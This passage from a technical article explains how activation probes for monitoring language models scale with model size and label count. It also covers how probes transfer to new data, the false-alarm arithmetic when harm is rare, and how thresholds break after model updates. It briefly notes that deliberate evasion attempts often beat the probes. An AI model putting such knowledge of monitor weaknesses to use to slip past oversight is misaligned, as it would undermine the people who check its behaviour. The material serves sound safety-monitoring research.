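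Minimal pairs also can't control the words that differ. For the harmful requests, a language model wrote each pair, and it used some words more on one side than the other. The word "never" appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than only on the harmless side. Editing reduced the difference to 7,377, out of about 520,000 pairs. Anyone building such pairs should run a bag-of-words classifier on them before trusting them.

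### A formula for the error

On Truth, the CC++ probe's error with plenty of labels falls steadily as the language model gets larger. If the model has $s$ billion weights, this lowest error, or floor, is about

$$\text{floor}(s) = A\,s^{-\alpha}$$

With $n$ labels, the error is

$$\text{error}(s,n) = \text{floor}(s) + \left(0.5 - \text{floor}(s)\right)\frac{B}{B + n\sqrt{s}}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that remains. It is 1 with no labels and approaches 0 as labels are added, so the formula works near chance, unlike a power law in $n$.

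For the Qwen2.5 family, Wu and Wei found these constants:

- $A = 0.147$ is the floor for a model with one billion weights.
- $\alpha = 0.216$ sets how fast the floor falls with size. Doubling the size multiplies it by 0.86.
- $B = 3{,}427$ is the number of labels that takes a one-billion-weight model halfway from guessing to its floor. For other sizes, the halfway point is $B/\sqrt{s}$.

Qwen2.5-7B actually has 7.62 billion weights. Its floor is $0.147 \times 7.62^{-0.216} = 0.095$, and its halfway point is $3{,}427/2.76$, or about 1,240 labels. With 10,000 labels, the predicted error is

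$$0.095 + 0.405 \times \frac{3{,}427}{3{,}427 + 27{,}600} = 0.14$$

The middle column below repeats this for other label counts. The last column uses the same floor but a halfway point of 2,132 labels, which Wu and Wei got by fitting the 7B model's own results.

| Labels | Formula for all sizes | Curve fitted to the 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
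| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The effect of cutting the number of training labels tenfold depends almost entirely on the starting number. Going from a million labels to 100,000 hardly increases the error, while going from 10,000 to 1,000 roughly doubles it. With 100 labels, the CC++ probe is barely better than guessing.

The formula underestimates how many labels this model needs. The 7B probe reached a measured error of 0.20 at about 6,200 labels and 0.15 at about 16,000. The formula predicts about 3,500 and 7,900, so somebody who relied on it would have bought only about half the labels they needed. The measured error stayed above 0.10 even with a million labels.

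Across all seven Qwen2.5 sizes and ten label counts, the formula's root-mean-square error was 0.030 and its largest error was 0.115. Using a separate halfway point for each model reduced the root-mean-square error to 0.017.

The constants also vary a lot between model families. For an 8-billion-weight model and 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with the Qwen2.5 constants but 0.11 with the constants for the newer Qwen3.5. Both the constants and the shape of the curve vary between tasks too. For plain harmful requests, the error falls much more gradually with labels than the formula allows. Adding a constant for steepness cut the typical gap between the formula and the measured error on that task from 0.040 to 0.012, so it seems worth including in a pilot on a new task.

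### Predicting a larger model

Wu and Wei tested the formula by fitting it to the smallest three or more models in a family and predicting the error for the next larger model. With the most labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05.

Neighbouring sizes often have similar errors, so part of this success is easy to match. A baseline prediction that the next model will have the same error as the largest one so far was within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the formula.

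Across whole learning curves, starting at 32 labels, only 47% of predictions were within 0.02. The formula therefore predicts a probe's eventual performance better than its performance with few labels, which is what someone with a small budget most needs to know. Checking the formula's predictions against results from a few hundred real labels would be useful before ordering thousands more.

The formula was fitted to base models, but companies usually deploy models that have been further trained as assistants. For the last-token probe on Truth, Wu and Wei compared the seven Qwen2.5 base models with their assistant versions. The formula fitted to the base models overestimated the error on the assistant versions every time, by 0.084 on average. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only one task, one model family and the simpler probe.

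### Which probe needs fewer labels

The last-token probe needs far fewer. These are the halfway points for Truth:

| Qwen2.5 model | Last-token probe: weights | Last-token probe: labels | CC++ probe: weights | CC++ probe: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 1,788 | 21,504 | 8,177 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 395 | 43,008 | 2,036 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 127 | 73,728 | 975 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 99 | 100,352 | 2,132 |
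| 14B | 5,120 | 65 | 245,760 | 846 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 63 | 327,680 | 1,356 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 15 | 655,360 | 243 |

At that point, each probe's error is halfway to its own floor, so the two label counts in each row don't correspond to exactly the same error. Still, with about 100 labels on the 7B model, the last-token probe has an error of roughly 0.3 and the CC++ probe close to 0.5.

The table suggests that the number of weights doesn't fully explain this. Within each column, the probes on larger models have more weights but mostly need fewer labels. Larger language models probably represent the difference between true and false more clearly, which makes it easier to find from a few examples. The trend isn't smooth, though, since the CC++ probe needed more than twice as many labels on the 7B model as on the 3B.

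With enough labels, the CC++ probe takes the lead. On Truth, it first led at 10,000 labels for the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 for the four smaller ones. Wu and Wei predicted from the smaller models that the curves for the 32B model would cross at 9,300 labels, and the curves crossed at 9,100.

That example favored the formulas. In 200 randomly chosen combinations of model and label count across all six tasks, they picked the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. A fixed rule of using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and CC++ above did so 68% of the time. When the formulas chose wrongly, the extra error averaged 0.006. With a few hundred labels, the last-token probe is a sensible default, so there is little need for the formulas.

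### Moving a probe to new data

All of these error rates were measured on test examples built the same way as the training examples. A probe with a low error rate on Truth can distinguish true database facts from false ones, but it might still miss a false claim in the middle of a long conversation.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. One cause is that when a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a harmful passage in a long document hardly changes the result. Taking the highest score instead and training on more varied data both helped, but deliberate attempts to evade the probes still often succeeded.

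Probes vary greatly in how well they transfer to new data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. Their mean AUROC on new, real-world datasets was above 0.91. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ordinary probes trained on one set of mathematics problems scored only 0.63 on another set, using the same language model.

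Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained a linear probe on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 labelled prompts, many of them written to be difficult. They used Gemma-3-27b-it, the same model as in Wang and colleagues' example. Their probe caught 99% of the 200 requests they tried from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' probe had caught none of the HarmBench requests. The two probes also used different layers, but the larger and more varied training set is probably the main reason for the improvement. So the failures Wang and colleagues found are a warning about narrow training data more than about probes in general.

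False alarms were the bigger problem. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts (its recall), but only 32.8% of the prompts it flagged were labelled toxic (its precision). On a set of texts that OpenAI had labelled for content moderation, recall was 85.4% and precision 54.1%.

Oldfield and colleagues mainly blame different definitions of harm. For example, their more complex probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat counts as harmless. If that's right, more labels from the original collection wouldn't help much, because they would teach the old definition, but a few hundred labels that follow the new one might help.

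### False alarms when harm is rare

Part of the low precision is simple arithmetic. If a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, and the probe flags a share $r$ of the harmful ones and $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

On ToxicChat, $r$ was 78.7% and $f$ was 12.5%. Keeping those two rates and changing only the share of harmful prompts gives:

| Harmful prompts | Precision |
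|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
| 7% | 32% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |

In a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, the probe would catch 787 of the harmful ones and raise about 125,000 false alarms. A test set of minimal pairs is always half positive, so precision measured on it would be far higher than in use. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of harmful prompts, so it is good for comparing probes but not for estimating the number of false alarms.

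A company would therefore set a much stricter threshold, which would miss more harm. The predicted error for the 7B model at 10,000 labels is 0.14, which is an AUROC of 0.86. At that AUROC, if the scores of true and false statements both followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of the true statements would catch only about 21% of the false ones.

Wu and Wei checked strict thresholds by refitting their formulas to the share of positives missed at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The formulas' typical error for the CC++ probe was between 0.022 and 0.058, depending on the task, which is only somewhat worse than for AUROC. Lower false-alarm rates are harder to measure because half of the 36,000 test examples are negative, so a rate of 0.1% corresponds to only 18 examples.

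A threshold can also stop working when the AUROC still looks fine. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), Tsatsos reused probes on updated versions of the language models they were trained on. Judged by AUROC, the probes were still usable, but on some of the updated models the old threshold flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

For these reasons, a monitoring probe needs separate tests for false alarms and for misses. Kramár and colleagues measure false alarms on ordinary traffic and on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and misses on several kinds of attack. They set the threshold using different kinds of data from those in the final test. They also have a language model check the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone.
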